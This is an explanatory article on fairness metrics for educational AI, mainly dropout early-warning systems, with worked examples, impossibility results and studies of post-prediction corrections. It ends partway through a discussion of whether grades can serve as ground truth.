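# Fairness Metrics and Tools for Educational AI, and Why General Definitions May Not Transfer

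## Educational AI and the standard definitions of fairness

Schools, universities and online learning platforms use artificial intelligence to predict which students will drop out, estimate what a student has mastered, score written work and tutor. Algorithmic fairness is the branch of research, mostly within computer science, that studies whether such systems treat some groups worse than others. It is best known for short mathematical definitions of equal treatment, which an auditor can check against a system's records. During the 2010s, computer scientists wrote most of the definitions now in use, with loans, hiring and bail as their standard examples. Researchers in education then adopted them.

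### Four kinds of system

An early warning system predicts which students are likely to fail or drop out, so that staff can step in. It need not use machine learning; *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) gives the example of a rule that triggers a warning when a student's grade average falls below a set level. Machine-learning versions are trained on past students' records and can pick up patterns that school leaders do not know about. A district with too few records can use another district's. The same work cites experimental evidence that these systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure.

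Wisconsin's public education department ran an early warning system from 2012 to 2023. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the system gave schools a risk score for every pupil in grades 6 to 9, calculated from more than 40 pieces of information. The department gave schools no set guidance on how to use the scores and did not systematically collect data on what schools did with them. A survey cited by Yang and colleagues (2024) in *DMP_AI* found that slightly more than half of US public high schools had an early warning system by 2016. The idea is still spreading. *"Smart Warning" to Detect Students' Academic Difficulties in Private Schools* (Bayoumi, 2026), an article in the Emirati newspaper *Emarat Al Youm*, describes private schools that use AI to spot struggling students and then draw up a support plan.

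Knowledge tracing estimates from a student's answers whether the student has mastered a skill. Tutoring software uses the estimate to choose between more practice and a new topic. These decisions are small and frequent, and the student may not notice them. Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, mention systems that skip a module the student has supposedly mastered, sometimes without telling the student.

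Automated scoring software predicts the mark a human grader would give an essay or a spoken answer. Its output may serve as practice feedback, or it may count towards a grade or a language test result that an admissions office will read.

Generative tutors, built on large language models, write explanations, hints and comments in free text. *FairAIED* (Chinta, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of fairness in educational AI, lists Coursera Coach as an example. It is hard to isolate a decision in these tutors, because each reply involves choosing what to tell the student and how much of the answer to give away. Publishers are adding AI features to school materials faster than anyone is testing them. *EdTech Is Rushing AI Integration Before Proving It Works* (Apfel, 2026) reports that EdReports, a nonprofit that reviews teaching materials, looked at ten vendors and found that only one included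 outside evidence that its AI features improved results.

### From a score to a flag

The standard definitions of fairness apply most directly to early-warning systems, so dropout prediction is the clearest example for learning them. Developers train and check the model on a recorded outcome, the label $Y$, which is 1 for a student who dropped out and 0 for one who stayed. The model gives each student a score $S$ between 0 and 1. Someone picks a threshold $t$, and the system flags every student who scores above it, predicting dropout ($\hat{Y}=1$). $G$ is the student's group. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome, which here is dropping out.

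Suppose a college has 100 students in group A, of whom 40 would drop out, and 100 in group B, of whom 20 would. In both groups, its model flags 75% of future dropouts and 20% of other students.

| | A: would drop out | A: would stay | B: would drop out | B: would stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 12 | 15 | 16 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 48 | 5 | 64 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 20 | 80 |

The 30 and the 15 are true positives, the 12 and the 16 are false positives (students wrongly flagged), and the 10 and the 5 are false negatives (students missed). Dividing down the columns gives the true positive rate (30 of 40, or 75%) and the false positive rate (12 of 60, or 20%). Dividing along the top row gives the positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that are correct.

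All of these numbers depend on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more future dropouts but also flags more students who would have stayed. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the ROC curve. The area under that curve, the AUC, is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen future dropout above a randomly chosen student who stays. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. In the example, both groups have a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 75%, but their ROC curves might differ at other thresholds. The education metric ABROCA measures the area between the two curves.

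### The definitions

Demographic parity holds when the system flags the same share of each group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B)$$

The main complaint against demographic parity is that its formula does not include the label. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, make two objections. A lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. In the example, a model that flagged exactly the 40 future dropouts in one group and the 20 in the other would fail.

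Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds instead. Among students with the same true outcome, each group must be flagged at the same rate:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=B), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

Equalised odds requires groups to have equal true positive rates ($y=1$) and equal false positive rates ($y=0$). A perfect predictor always satisfies this condition, but a real one often does so only if the school sets a different threshold for each group. Kizilcec and Lee point out that many people will see separate thresholds as unfair in themselves, since two students with the same score can then be treated differently.

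Equal opportunity keeps only the $y=1$ half of equalised odds. Hardt and colleagues use 1 for the outcome people want, such as repaying a loan or winning a promotion, but dropout models usually use 1 for dropping out. With that coding, equal opportunity means that future dropouts in both groups are equally likely to be flagged. If graduation is coded as 1, the same formula equalises the rate at which students who would have graduated are wrongly flagged. Two auditors can therefore both report "equal opportunity" after comparing different error rates.

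Predictive parity looks along the rows of the table. Of the students the system flags, the same share in each group must really go on to drop out:

$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=A) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, G=B)$$

Predictive parity means that a flag is equally likely to be right for students in each group. Kizilcec and Lee show that this is a weak guarantee on its own. If 25% of men and 50% of women drop out, a model can satisfy it by flagging every man, so that a quarter of those flags are right, and only a handful of women, chosen so that a quarter of those flags are also right. Most of the women who need help then get none.

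Calibration applies the same idea to the score before anyone sets a threshold:

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=A) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=B) \quad \text{for every } s$$

Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) uses this version. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses a stricter one, in which the score must also be a true probability, so 30% of the students in each group who score 0.3 drop out. Calibrated scores can still violate predictive parity once a threshold is applied. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and most flagged students in group A score about 0.9 while most in group B score about 0.6. Then roughly 90% of the flagged students in A drop out, compared with roughly 60% in B.

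For the college above, the definitions come out as follows.

| Definition | Quantity compared | Group A | Group B | Holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share flagged | 42% | 31% | No |
| Equal opportunity | Future dropouts flagged | 75% | 75% | Yes |
| Equalised odds | Future dropouts flagged; others flagged | 75%; 20% | 75%; 20% | Yes |
| Predictive parity | Flags that are right | 71% | 48% | No |

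An adviser in this college who acts on a flag will be right slightly less than half the time for group B students and more than two-thirds of the time for group A students.

All of these conditions compare group averages, so an individual student can be badly treated even when they all hold. To address this, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed individual fairness, which requires that similar people receive similar treatment. Formally, a classifier $M$ assigns each person a probability distribution over outcomes, and for any two people $x$ and $y$ it must satisfy $D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x,y)$, where $d$ measures how different the two people are for the task at hand and $D$ measures how different their distributions are. If two students are equally well prepared for a course, the model should not put one at 70% risk and the other at 30%. The definition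 therefore depends on the choice of $d$. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that finding a defensible one is among the hardest parts of the scheme, and suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it.

Counterfactual fairness, from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, requires that a prediction stay the same in a world where the same person belonged to a different group:

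$$P(\hat{Y}_{G \leftarrow A}(U)=y \mid X=x, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}_{G \leftarrow B}(U)=y \mid X=x, G=A)$$

$X$ is the student's record and $U$ the unobserved background factors. The analyst infers $U$ from the record, changes the student's group, recalculates everything that group membership influences, and predicts again. The imagined student may therefore have gone to a different school or earned different grades. This requires a causal model of how group membership affects the record, and the data alone cannot confirm that the model is right. Kusner and colleagues worked through the case of predicting success in law school. A predictor is certain to meet the definition if it uses only information that group membership does not affect, but in education there may be very little of that. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that the condition amounts in practice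 to demographic parity. If so, the objections to demographic parity also apply to it.

### Why they cannot all hold

The failures in the college example do not come from a bad model. The share of a group that the system flags is

$$P(\hat{Y}=1) = p \cdot TPR + (1-p) \cdot FPR$$

where $p$ is the base rate and $TPR$ and $FPR$ are the true and false positive rates. With 75% and 20% in both groups, this gives 42% when $p$ is 0.4 and 31% when $p$ is 0.2. As long as the model catches future dropouts more often than it flags others, equal error rates and unequal base rates must produce unequal shares. Bringing group B up to 42 flags would mean eleven more, and since the model misses only five future dropouts there, at least six of the eleven would go to students who were never going to leave.

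Chouldechova worked out the clash between equalised odds and predictive parity. For any yes-or-no prediction,

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \cdot (1-FNR)$$

where $PPV$ is the share of flags that are right and $FNR$ the share of future dropouts missed. Hold $PPV$ and $FNR$ equal across groups, and the false positive rate has to move with the base rate. In the college, suppose somebody improved the model for group B until 71% of its flags were right there too, while it still caught 75% of future dropouts. The formula gives a false positive rate of 7.5%, or 6 students in 80. Group A's would still be 20%. A student in group A who was going to stay would now be almost three times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group B.

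Group B has more students who will stay, so the same false positive rate produces more wrong flags. It also has fewer students who will drop out, so the same true positive rate produces fewer correct flags.

Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending. ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that its high-risk ratings were right equally often for both groups. Both claims were correct. Because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, the tool could not achieve both kinds of parity.

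Kleinberg and colleagues proved a more general result for scores, without a threshold. They showed that a model can meet three conditions together only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The first condition is that scores are calibrated within each group, in the strict sense. The second is that people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups, and the third is that the same holds for people who do not have it.

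A few lines of algebra show why. Calibration forces the scores in a group to add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome. Let $x$ be the average score of those who have it and $z$ the average score of those who do not, both the same across groups. Then $p\,x + (1-p)\,z = p$, and so

$$z = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-x)$$

The fraction is 2/3 for group A and 1/4 for group B. The same values of $x$ and $z$ can satisfy both equations only if $x=1$ and $z=0$, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the three conditions can hold approximately only if prediction is approximately perfect or base rates are approximately equal.

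Researchers have found the same conflicts in education. Baker and Hawn, in *Algorithmic Bias in Education*, cite analyses of automated scoring in English proficiency exams and of a model that predicted above-median grades in required college courses. Choosing a different model does not solve the problem, because the ranking of models changes with the measure. *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems* (2022) compared six models on student records. On one data set, a small neural network had the largest gap between groups by demographic parity (0.063) and the smallest by equalised odds (0.125), while a support vector machine had the smallest gap by demographic parity (0.015) and the largest by equalised odds (0.328).

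A school therefore has to choose between definitions of fairness, and it cannot make that choice on mathematical grounds. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) favours equalised odds for predicting grades and dropout but acknowledges limits to where it applies. Kizilcec and Lee would first ask what happens to a student who is flagged, since a system that leads to academic probation may call for a different measure from one that assigns a personal tutor.

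### What the definitions take for granted

Their point about probation and tutors is one instance of a wider difficulty. The standard definitions work most simply when one decision is favourable to everybody, the label can be trusted, the outcome is yes or no, the groups are large, and the system is handing out a fixed good. Lending comes reasonably close to meeting all five conditions, but education often breaks each of them. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, a catalogue of the assumptions behind these definitions, note that the literature takes lending and bail as its main cases and often reduces even those to two options, grant or deny and release or detain.

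Everyone who applies for a loan wants it, but a student flagged by an early warning system may not want what follows, which could be a tutor, a worried email or probation. A high false positive rate can therefore help or harm the students who are wrongly flagged, depending on what the flag leads to. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) makes the general point that unfairness arises from the decision about how to use a prediction, not from the prediction alone.

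Equalised odds and predictive parity both compare a system's predictions with a label. In lending, the label may be whether somebody repaid a loan, which is close to a matter of fact, although Mitchell and colleagues point out that lenders know this only for people who received a loan. A grade records a teacher's judgement, and Kizilcec and Lee list biased grading and unequal access to study resources among the things that can lower it. A model that reproduced prejudiced grades exactly would satisfy equalised odds, because a perfect copy of the label always does.

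The yes-or-no condition does not hold outside early-warning systems. Essay scores fall on a scale, mastery estimates are probabilities that the software updates after each answer, and generative tutors produce paragraphs. Hardt and colleagues defined equalised odds for outcomes of any kind, but they worked mainly with binary outcomes.

They also set aside the problem of small samples. In the two-valued case, the definition depends on only eight numbers, which they treated as known. That is reasonable for a credit bureau, but some groups in educational data are too small for it. Baker and Hawn describe a university graduation model with data on more than 14,000 students, only 44 of them Indigenous, and its performance for those 44 was very unstable. If a fifth of them left without a degree, the true positive rate would be calculated from about nine people, and missing one more student would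 change it by about eleven percentage points.

Loans, jobs and places on a course already exist before an algorithm helps allocate them, so the fairness question is who gets them. A tutoring system is supposed to produce learning, which has no fixed supply. Two groups of students can both gain while the gap between them grows, and Kizilcec and Lee say most studies of educational technology have found this. None of the formulas above contains a term for how much anyone learned. For reasons like these, some researchers have called for fairness metrics designed for education.

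In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) use the term "portability trap" for carrying a method across such differences without noticing them. A tool designed for one social setting can mislead or do harm in another. They argue that the culture of computer science makes the trap easy to fall into, because programmers prize code that works anywhere and machine learning sorts problems by type of task. Reoffending, loan default and poor performance at work all become "binary classification" and go through the same software, and student dropout appears to fit the same category easily. Much fairness research then treats its chosen definition of fairness as another reusable part.

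Some of the standard definitions of fairness were used in education long before they reached lending, so the argument that they don't transfer can be taken too far. Chouldechova notes that calibration is an accepted standard in educational and psychological testing, and Baker and Hawn trace many of the modern formulas to work on test bias in the 1960s and 1970s. The arithmetic is the same in a college as in a bank, but the reasons for caring about one rate more than another may not carry over. To judge which rate matters more, an auditor needs to know what the school will do with the result.

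A system may transfer poorly even between institutions of the same kind. Selbst and colleagues warn that this can happen between two courts, because local concerns about fairness can differ. Wisconsin's schools all received the same kind of risk score, with no set guidance for acting on it. One school could have responded to a high score with extra tutoring and another by steering the pupil towards easier courses, and every fairness figure calculated from the flags would have been the same for both.

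## When being flagged helps a student and when it harms

A loan approval is good news for the applicant, but a flag from an early warning system can help or harm a student. It can lead to tutoring, or to lower expectations and placement in an easier course.

### What follows a flag

There is little evidence that flagging students helps them. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton et al., 2023) describes a 2014 US Department of Education trial that randomly assigned about half of 73 schools to adopt an early warning system. After a year, the schools with the system had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but no fewer suspensions and no fewer students with low grades.

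Perdomo and colleagues then studied on-time graduation in Wisconsin, where the state's system divided a continuous score into risk categories. Pupils just above and just below a cutoff were almost identical except for their label. By comparing them, the researchers estimated that the higher-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%, so the label may have helped or had no effect. In the high-risk category, 70% of pupils graduated on time, against nearly 97% in the low-risk category. Even if the label had raised graduation by the full 12%, most high-risk pupils would have graduated on time without it.

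A risk label can also harm a student. *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (2026) warns that staff who see the label may treat the student differently and offer less support, and so cause the outcome the model predicted. It recommends that institutions measure whether flagging helps or harms students. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes a Black graduate, Christopher Lyons, who said the system made students of colour feel "like they automatically have less." The students The Markup interviewed had not known the system existed.

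Some developers deliberately hide the label from students. *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025) describes a risk system called CAPIRE that shows its categories only to staff, who are meant to present any help as an opportunity. This may spare students the stigma, but it doesn't address how the label affects staff expectations. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that dropout prediction reproduces injustice however accurate it is, because it continues a long-standing habit of stigmatising "the dropout". If that is right, equal error rates cannot make such a system fair.

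Schools can also direct help without labelling individual pupils. Mia Townsend, a former Milwaukee pupil, told The Markup, in *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), that officials should use such data to improve conditions in "higher-risk" areas. Perdomo and colleagues reach a similar position from Wisconsin data. They found that facts about a pupil's school and district identify a group for extra help about as well as individual scores do, and that five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. They caution that the result depends on how segregated Wisconsin's districts are and may not hold in a place like New York City.

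### Which prediction is the favourable one

Jannik Dunkelau and Manh Khoi Duong, in *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction*, keep the idea of a favourable outcome but let it differ from student to student. A school makes the prediction to decide who needs help, so "will succeed" is not the favourable prediction for every student. The favourable prediction is a flag ($\hat{Y}=1$) for a student who would otherwise drop out ($Y=1$) and no flag ($\hat{Y}=0$) for a student who would graduate anyway ($Y=0$), so it is always the correct one, $\hat{Y}=Y$. Unlike borrowers, students also never applied for the help.

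On this view, there is no reason to flag the same share of each group when the groups differ in need, so demographic parity is not a useful measure. Equalised odds is useful because it compares how often the system is right for each group. Dunkelau and Duong also defend it by arguing about how far to trust recorded grades. *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models* (2023), a study of dropout models at four US universities, likewise treats neither a prediction of dropping out nor one of staying as inherently advantageous. It rejects demographic parity and instead compares how well the model ranks students in each group.

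Dunkelau and Duong also argue that a system that satisfies equalised odds should shrink the gap between groups in the long run. If a disadvantaged group has more students at risk, the system will flag more of them, and more of them will get help. This depends on whether the help works, and the Wisconsin estimate does not show whether it does.

The reframing fits a flag that brings support to those who need it and is a nuisance to everybody else. If a flag instead brings an optional free tutor, nearly everybody is better off flagged, since even a student who would have passed anyway may be glad of the help. If a flag bars a student from a course, nearly everybody is better off without one, including some who would have struggled there. This last case is close to lending, and it is realistic. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* notes that predictions of course performance can encourage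 students to take advanced classes, but can also lead to tracking, which narrows what they go on to study. *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* calls for checking whether recommendations of this sort differ between groups once legitimate factors are held equal.

### The same model under two codings

Whether a prediction favours a student depends on how it is used, so developers disagree about which outcome to code as positive, and the choice can reverse the result of an audit. Suppose a model scores two groups of 100 students, each with 40 who would drop out and 60 who would stay.

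| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Future dropouts missed | 10 of 40 (25%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Other students wrongly flagged | 12 of 60 (20%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |

Equal opportunity compares true positive rates across groups, so the same predictions for the same students can pass or fail depending on which outcome is the positive class. If "at risk" is the positive class, the true positive rate is the share of future dropouts the model flags. It is 75% in both groups, so the model passes. If "success" is the positive class, it is the share of successful students the model predicts will succeed. That is 80% in group C and 60% in group D, so the model fails by 20 points.

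Equalised odds fails under either coding because it compares both error rates. Predictive parity depends on the coding. If "at risk" is the positive class, it compares the share of flags that are correct, 71% against 56%. If "success" is the positive class, it compares the share of unflagged students who stay, 83% against 78%.

Published work on colleges uses both codings. *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?* (2021) uses "equal opportunity" to mean that a model identifies the same share of actual dropouts in each group. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, use it to mean that a model correctly predicts success for the same share of successful students in each group. Reporting the shares of students missed and wrongly flagged, under those names, avoids the confusion.

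### What each error costs

The harm from group D's extra false alarms depends on what the flag does. If it brings tutoring, a missed student may leave without a degree, while a wrongly flagged one loses some time and perhaps some confidence. Suppose, for illustration, that missing a student does five units of harm and wrongly flagging one does one unit. Group C then bears 62 units and group D 74, about a fifth more. If the flag bars students from a course, the weights might be reversed, since a wrongly flagged student is kept out of a course they would have passed. Group C then bears 70 units and group D 130, nearly twice as much.

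Two published rules of thumb follow this logic. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021) advises equalising recall across groups when a positive prediction brings help, and precision when it brings punishment. Recall is the share of people in need whom the system finds, and precision is the share of positive predictions that are right. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, also recommend recall when the decision brings help, but would compare false positives when it is punitive.

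These rules can give opposite results for punitive flags. In each group, the college in the earlier worked example wrongly flagged 20% of the students who would stay, but its flags were right 71% of the time in group A and 48% in group B. It therefore meets the standard of equal false positive rates but not that of equal precision. When a flag bars students from a course, the false positive rate seems the better guide, because it gives a capable student's chance of being shut out. Precision matters more to an official deciding whether a flag is strong enough evidence to act on.

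### When there are too few places

Dunkelau and Duong's reframing assumes that everyone who needs help can get it, but in practice advisers have limited hours. The same college has 60 future dropouts, 40 in group A and 20 in group B. If its advisers can see only 30 students, half of the students in need will go without help even if its model predicts perfectly.

Equal opportunity now requires 20 places for group A and 10 for group B, so that half of the future dropouts in each are helped. Demographic parity gives each group 15 places, which reaches 38% of the future dropouts in A and 75% of those in B. If the advisers take the 30 highest risk scores, the list could come entirely from group A. A perfect predictor satisfies equalised odds when the college can act on every prediction, but this is no longer guaranteed when places are limited. Each place given to one group now leaves one fewer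 for the other, as with loans. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) shows that when resources are limited, some fairness definitions can cause an unbounded loss of usefulness compared with choosing the best candidates. It proposes a variant of equal opportunity that keeps this loss bounded.

Rodolfa and colleagues tested equal recall in El Salvador, where the education ministry wanted to support students at risk of leaving school but could not afford to reach them all. They looked for the 10,000 students at highest risk in the state of San Salvador, from yearly cohorts of about 300,000. Nationally, between 15% and 29% of students failed to return each year. Even at 15%, 45,000 students in a cohort would leave, so a perfect model could reach fewer than a quarter of them. Before any correction, recall differed by as much as 250% between over-age students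 (those far older than is usual for their grade) and the rest.

Their correction ranks students by risk within each group, then fills the 10,000 places from the top of each ranking so that it catches the same share of each group's future dropouts. The researchers worked out the split on one year's students and tested it on a later year's. Precision changed by less than one percentage point, as it did in the three other cases they studied, which were mental health outreach to people released from jail, housing inspections and a crowdfunding site for schools. They suggest that a short list helps because many students just above and just below a high cut-off are in real need, so exchanging some for others wastes few places. With a longer list, the correction might reduce precision more. The Salvadoran result also has wide error bars because it rests on few yearly comparisons.

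Other work has found larger losses from fairness constraints. In *Operationalizing Fairness*, Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026) limited selection to 25% of people, using data on income, reoffending and diabetes, none of it from education. In 81% of 9,000 configurations, the limit alone determined the threshold, so adjusting the weight given to fairness changed nothing. Their version of equalised odds found between 24% and 26% of the people in need, about the same as random selection. Their own method found 41% to 70%, but left gaps in recall between groups of 25 percentage points on the income data and 32 on the reoffending data. Because their version of equalised odds did no better than chance, it is weak evidence of how a good implementation would perform. Rodolfa and colleagues had also equalised only recall, with a separate cut-off for each group, whereas Singh and colleagues insist on one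 cut-off for everybody because US law forbids separate ones by race or sex in hiring. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) reports losses closer to those of Rodolfa and colleagues. Averaged over levels of resources, equal opportunity reduced recall by 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points on six data sets, and demographic parity by up to 6.2, but the loss varied heavily with the number of places.

### Correcting predictions after the model has made them

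Colleges often buy early warning systems under contracts that forbid them to inspect or retrain the model. They can still adjust its output, so researchers often recommend corrections applied after prediction.

*Algorithmic unfairness mitigation in student models* (Stinar and Bosch, 2022) tested four fairness corrections on three kinds of model that predicted whether Texas students would pass the state's standardised test, using records on more than five million students. Two of the corrections were applied before training and two after prediction. Fairness measures improved by 22% on average, but the uncorrected models were weak, with AUCs between 0.58 and 0.62, and both post-prediction corrections lowered every model's AUC below 0.5, the level of guessing. One of the corrections applied before training changed the data so that some students recorded as female were instead recorded as Asian.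 Stinar and Bosch concluded that support based on such models could go to students who do not need it and miss those who do. Because the models were weak before correction, the study is better evidence that corrections can go wrong than of how often they do.

McConvey and colleagues published a much fuller test in September 2026, using the records of a public college in Ontario, Canada. Neither the college's staff nor the researchers could see inside the commercial platform the college used, so the researchers built a replica. They trained the same general type of model, an ensemble of decision trees, on half of 168,550 records of students entering their first semester (97,599 domestic and 70,951 international). The model used 46 pieces of information available at enrolment to predict whether a student would complete the programme in the permitted time, and its AUC was 0.863. The researchers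 then treated the replica as if they could not see inside it either. They applied six published corrections to its outputs and checked the results on 42,138 students held back from training. One of the six also used student records to build a substitute model. They dropped a seventh correction, partly because it would have needed months of computing time.

McConvey and colleagues introduced a method called error-type profiling to judge the corrections. For each group, they compared both kinds of error before and after a correction and considered how the change would affect an adviser's list of flagged students. Some corrections shorten the list and leave more struggling students off it, some make it too long for advisers to work through, and some barely change it. Because McConvey and colleagues code predicted success as positive, their false positive rate is the share of struggling students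 the system misses, and their true positive rate is the share of successful students it leaves unflagged. The table restates their results in terms of flags.

| Correction | Group | Flagged | Struggling students missed | Successful students wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Domestic | 24.4% | 43.8% | 7.9% |
| | International | 8.4% | 56.3% | 1.9% |
| Reject option | Domestic | 28.7% | 38.4% | 11.7% |
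| | International | 7.9% | 58.2% | 1.7% |
| Bias mitigation | Domestic | 24.4% | 43.8% | 7.9% |
| | International | 4.4% | 77.3% | 1.0% |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction | Domestic | 53.0% | 16.4% | 37.1% |
| | International | 56.4% | 8.7% | 50.0% |

The reject option changes only uncertain predictions, with scores between 0.4 and 0.6. It predicts success for uncertain students in the disadvantaged group and failure for uncertain students in the others. The researchers treated the smallest group as disadvantaged, which here meant international students. The model already flagged them far less often than domestic students, and the correction widened the difference from 16 points to about 21.

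Bias mitigation uses the substitute model to estimate how a student's prediction would change if the student belonged to another group, and replaces predictions that look biased. It also defined disadvantage by group size. It changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and widened the difference in flagging to 20 points. The share of struggling international students it missed rose from 56% to 77%. The reported rates imply that about 580 of the 706 students it removed from the list did not complete their programmes. It made the same 706 changes for residency with each of 20 random seeds.

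McConvey and colleagues describe international students as the group that was already advantaged, because the model predicted success for more of them. But if a flag brings an adviser's help, the system served international students worse from the start, since it missed 56% of those who would struggle, against 44% of domestic students. The corrections treated a prediction of success as a benefit, like an approved loan, so they tried to help international students by taking them off the list. When the researchers reran the reject option with domestic students as the disadvantaged group, the difference in flagging fell to under 9 points, and the shares of struggling students missed became similar, at 50% for domestic and 46% for international students. Bias mitigation, rerun the same way, changed nothing. The researchers stress that neither rule settles which group is disadvantaged.

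A third correction, called modification with bias scores, met its fairness target for gender but made the system less useful. The target was equal opportunity to within five percentage points, which under the researchers' coding means that similar shares of successful students are wrongly flagged. The method met it by removing the flags from 4,842 students. The share of successful students wrongly flagged fell from 3.4% to 0.2% for women and from 6.9% to 0.5% for men, but the share of struggling students the system missed rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men. If the researchers had coded "at risk" as the positive class, the same predictions would have failed the same test, with a gap of 10 points between women and men. Before the correction, the wrongly flagged rates for men and women were already less than four points apart, so the gap it closed probably involved the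 42 test students recorded as "unknown gender", a group too small for stable rates.

The researchers' version of group-balanced conformal prediction sets a separate cut-off for each group so that about half of every group is predicted to succeed. It came closest to demographic parity and missed far fewer struggling students, but it did so by flagging roughly half of the college. With 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 people to contact in the first weeks of term. The other two corrections left the original errors almost unchanged. McConvey and colleagues call a correction "fairness theatre" when it makes dashboard figures converge while students' burdens stay the same or get worse.

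The study covers one college and a simulated vendor. McConvey and colleagues could not check whether their replica's predictions resemble those of the real system, and they do not expect the exact rates to apply elsewhere. They do expect the general patterns to recur, such as corrections that go wrong when developers assume who is disadvantaged. Because they used past records, they could not see how advisers or students would respond to a changed list. The data also did not include students' race or disability status.

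Their results do not rule out every correction applied after prediction, because none of the six fixed the length of the list and then equalised the share of struggling students missed, as Rodolfa and colleagues did in El Salvador. That method needs no assumption about which group is disadvantaged, since measured recall determines which groups gain places on the list. It needs only the model's scores, each student's group and past outcomes, all of which the Ontario researchers had. It would still rely on the college's records to define who struggled, and those records count a student who transferred to another institution as unsuccessful, the same as one who failed.

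## Whether grades and graduation records can be taken as the truth

Equalised odds compares groups' error rates among students with the same recorded outcome. In an audit of dropout predictions, the "future dropouts" are the students a college recorded as leaving, and the "wrongly flagged" students are flagged students it recorded as staying. If those records are wrong more often for one group than for another, the measured error rates will be wrong too, and the audit cannot detect this.

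### What a college records and what it wants to know

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the quality a decision should depend on, which they call the construct, from what someone has measured. How much a student has learned is a construct, and a grade is an observation of it. In their running example, a university admissions office that values grit and intelligence cannot observe either directly, so it may use a survey score for grit and an IQ score for intelligence.

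Ordinary statistical methods for noisy data can deal with random measurement error. Friedler and colleagues worry more about what they call structural bias, where measurement distorts the differences between groups more than the differences within them. They cite research finding that verbal questions on the SAT, a US admissions test, worked differently for African-American students, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of those students' ability.

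Nobody can observe the construct directly, so anyone who relies on the records has to assume something about it. Friedler and colleagues describe two such assumptions, which they call worldviews. Under "what you see is what you get", the records reflect the construct closely. Under "we're all equal", the groups do not differ in the construct, so a gap in the records comes from something else. Suppose 40% of one group and 20% of another fail a course. Under "what you see is what you get", the share of students who failed to learn the material is twice as high in the group with more failures. Under "we're all equal", both groups learned it equally well, and something about the exam or the marking produced the gap.

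"We're all equal" can also mean that the groups may really differ, but the decision should treat them as if they did not, because the difference comes from things outside the students' control, such as the quality of the local school. The mathematics is the same under both readings. Friedler and colleagues follow John Roemer, a theorist of equal opportunity, in saying that the choice to treat groups as equal depends on timing. A university that wants to reward what applicants have achieved by the age of 18 may accept the records as they stand, while one that sees admissions as a social equaliser will treat groups as equal whatever the records show.

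### An argument from worldview to metric

In *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction*, Dunkelau and Duong use these worldviews to argue for equalised odds.

1. The worldview determines the metric. Demographic parity suits "we're all equal", and equalised odds suits "what you see is what you get".
2. Performance prediction fits "what you see is what you get", because earlier grades largely determine later ones.
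3. Equalised odds is therefore the right test for performance prediction.

Dunkelau and Duong's argument depends mostly on their claim about earlier grades. They cite research showing that grading is unfair, but argue that later results follow from grades once those grades are on the record. They give the example of a master's programme that admits anyone whose final average is above a set level. A student's existing grades largely determine that average, so differences in earlier grades explain the differences between groups in who qualifies. They hold that this is true even where a discriminatory system marks minority students down.

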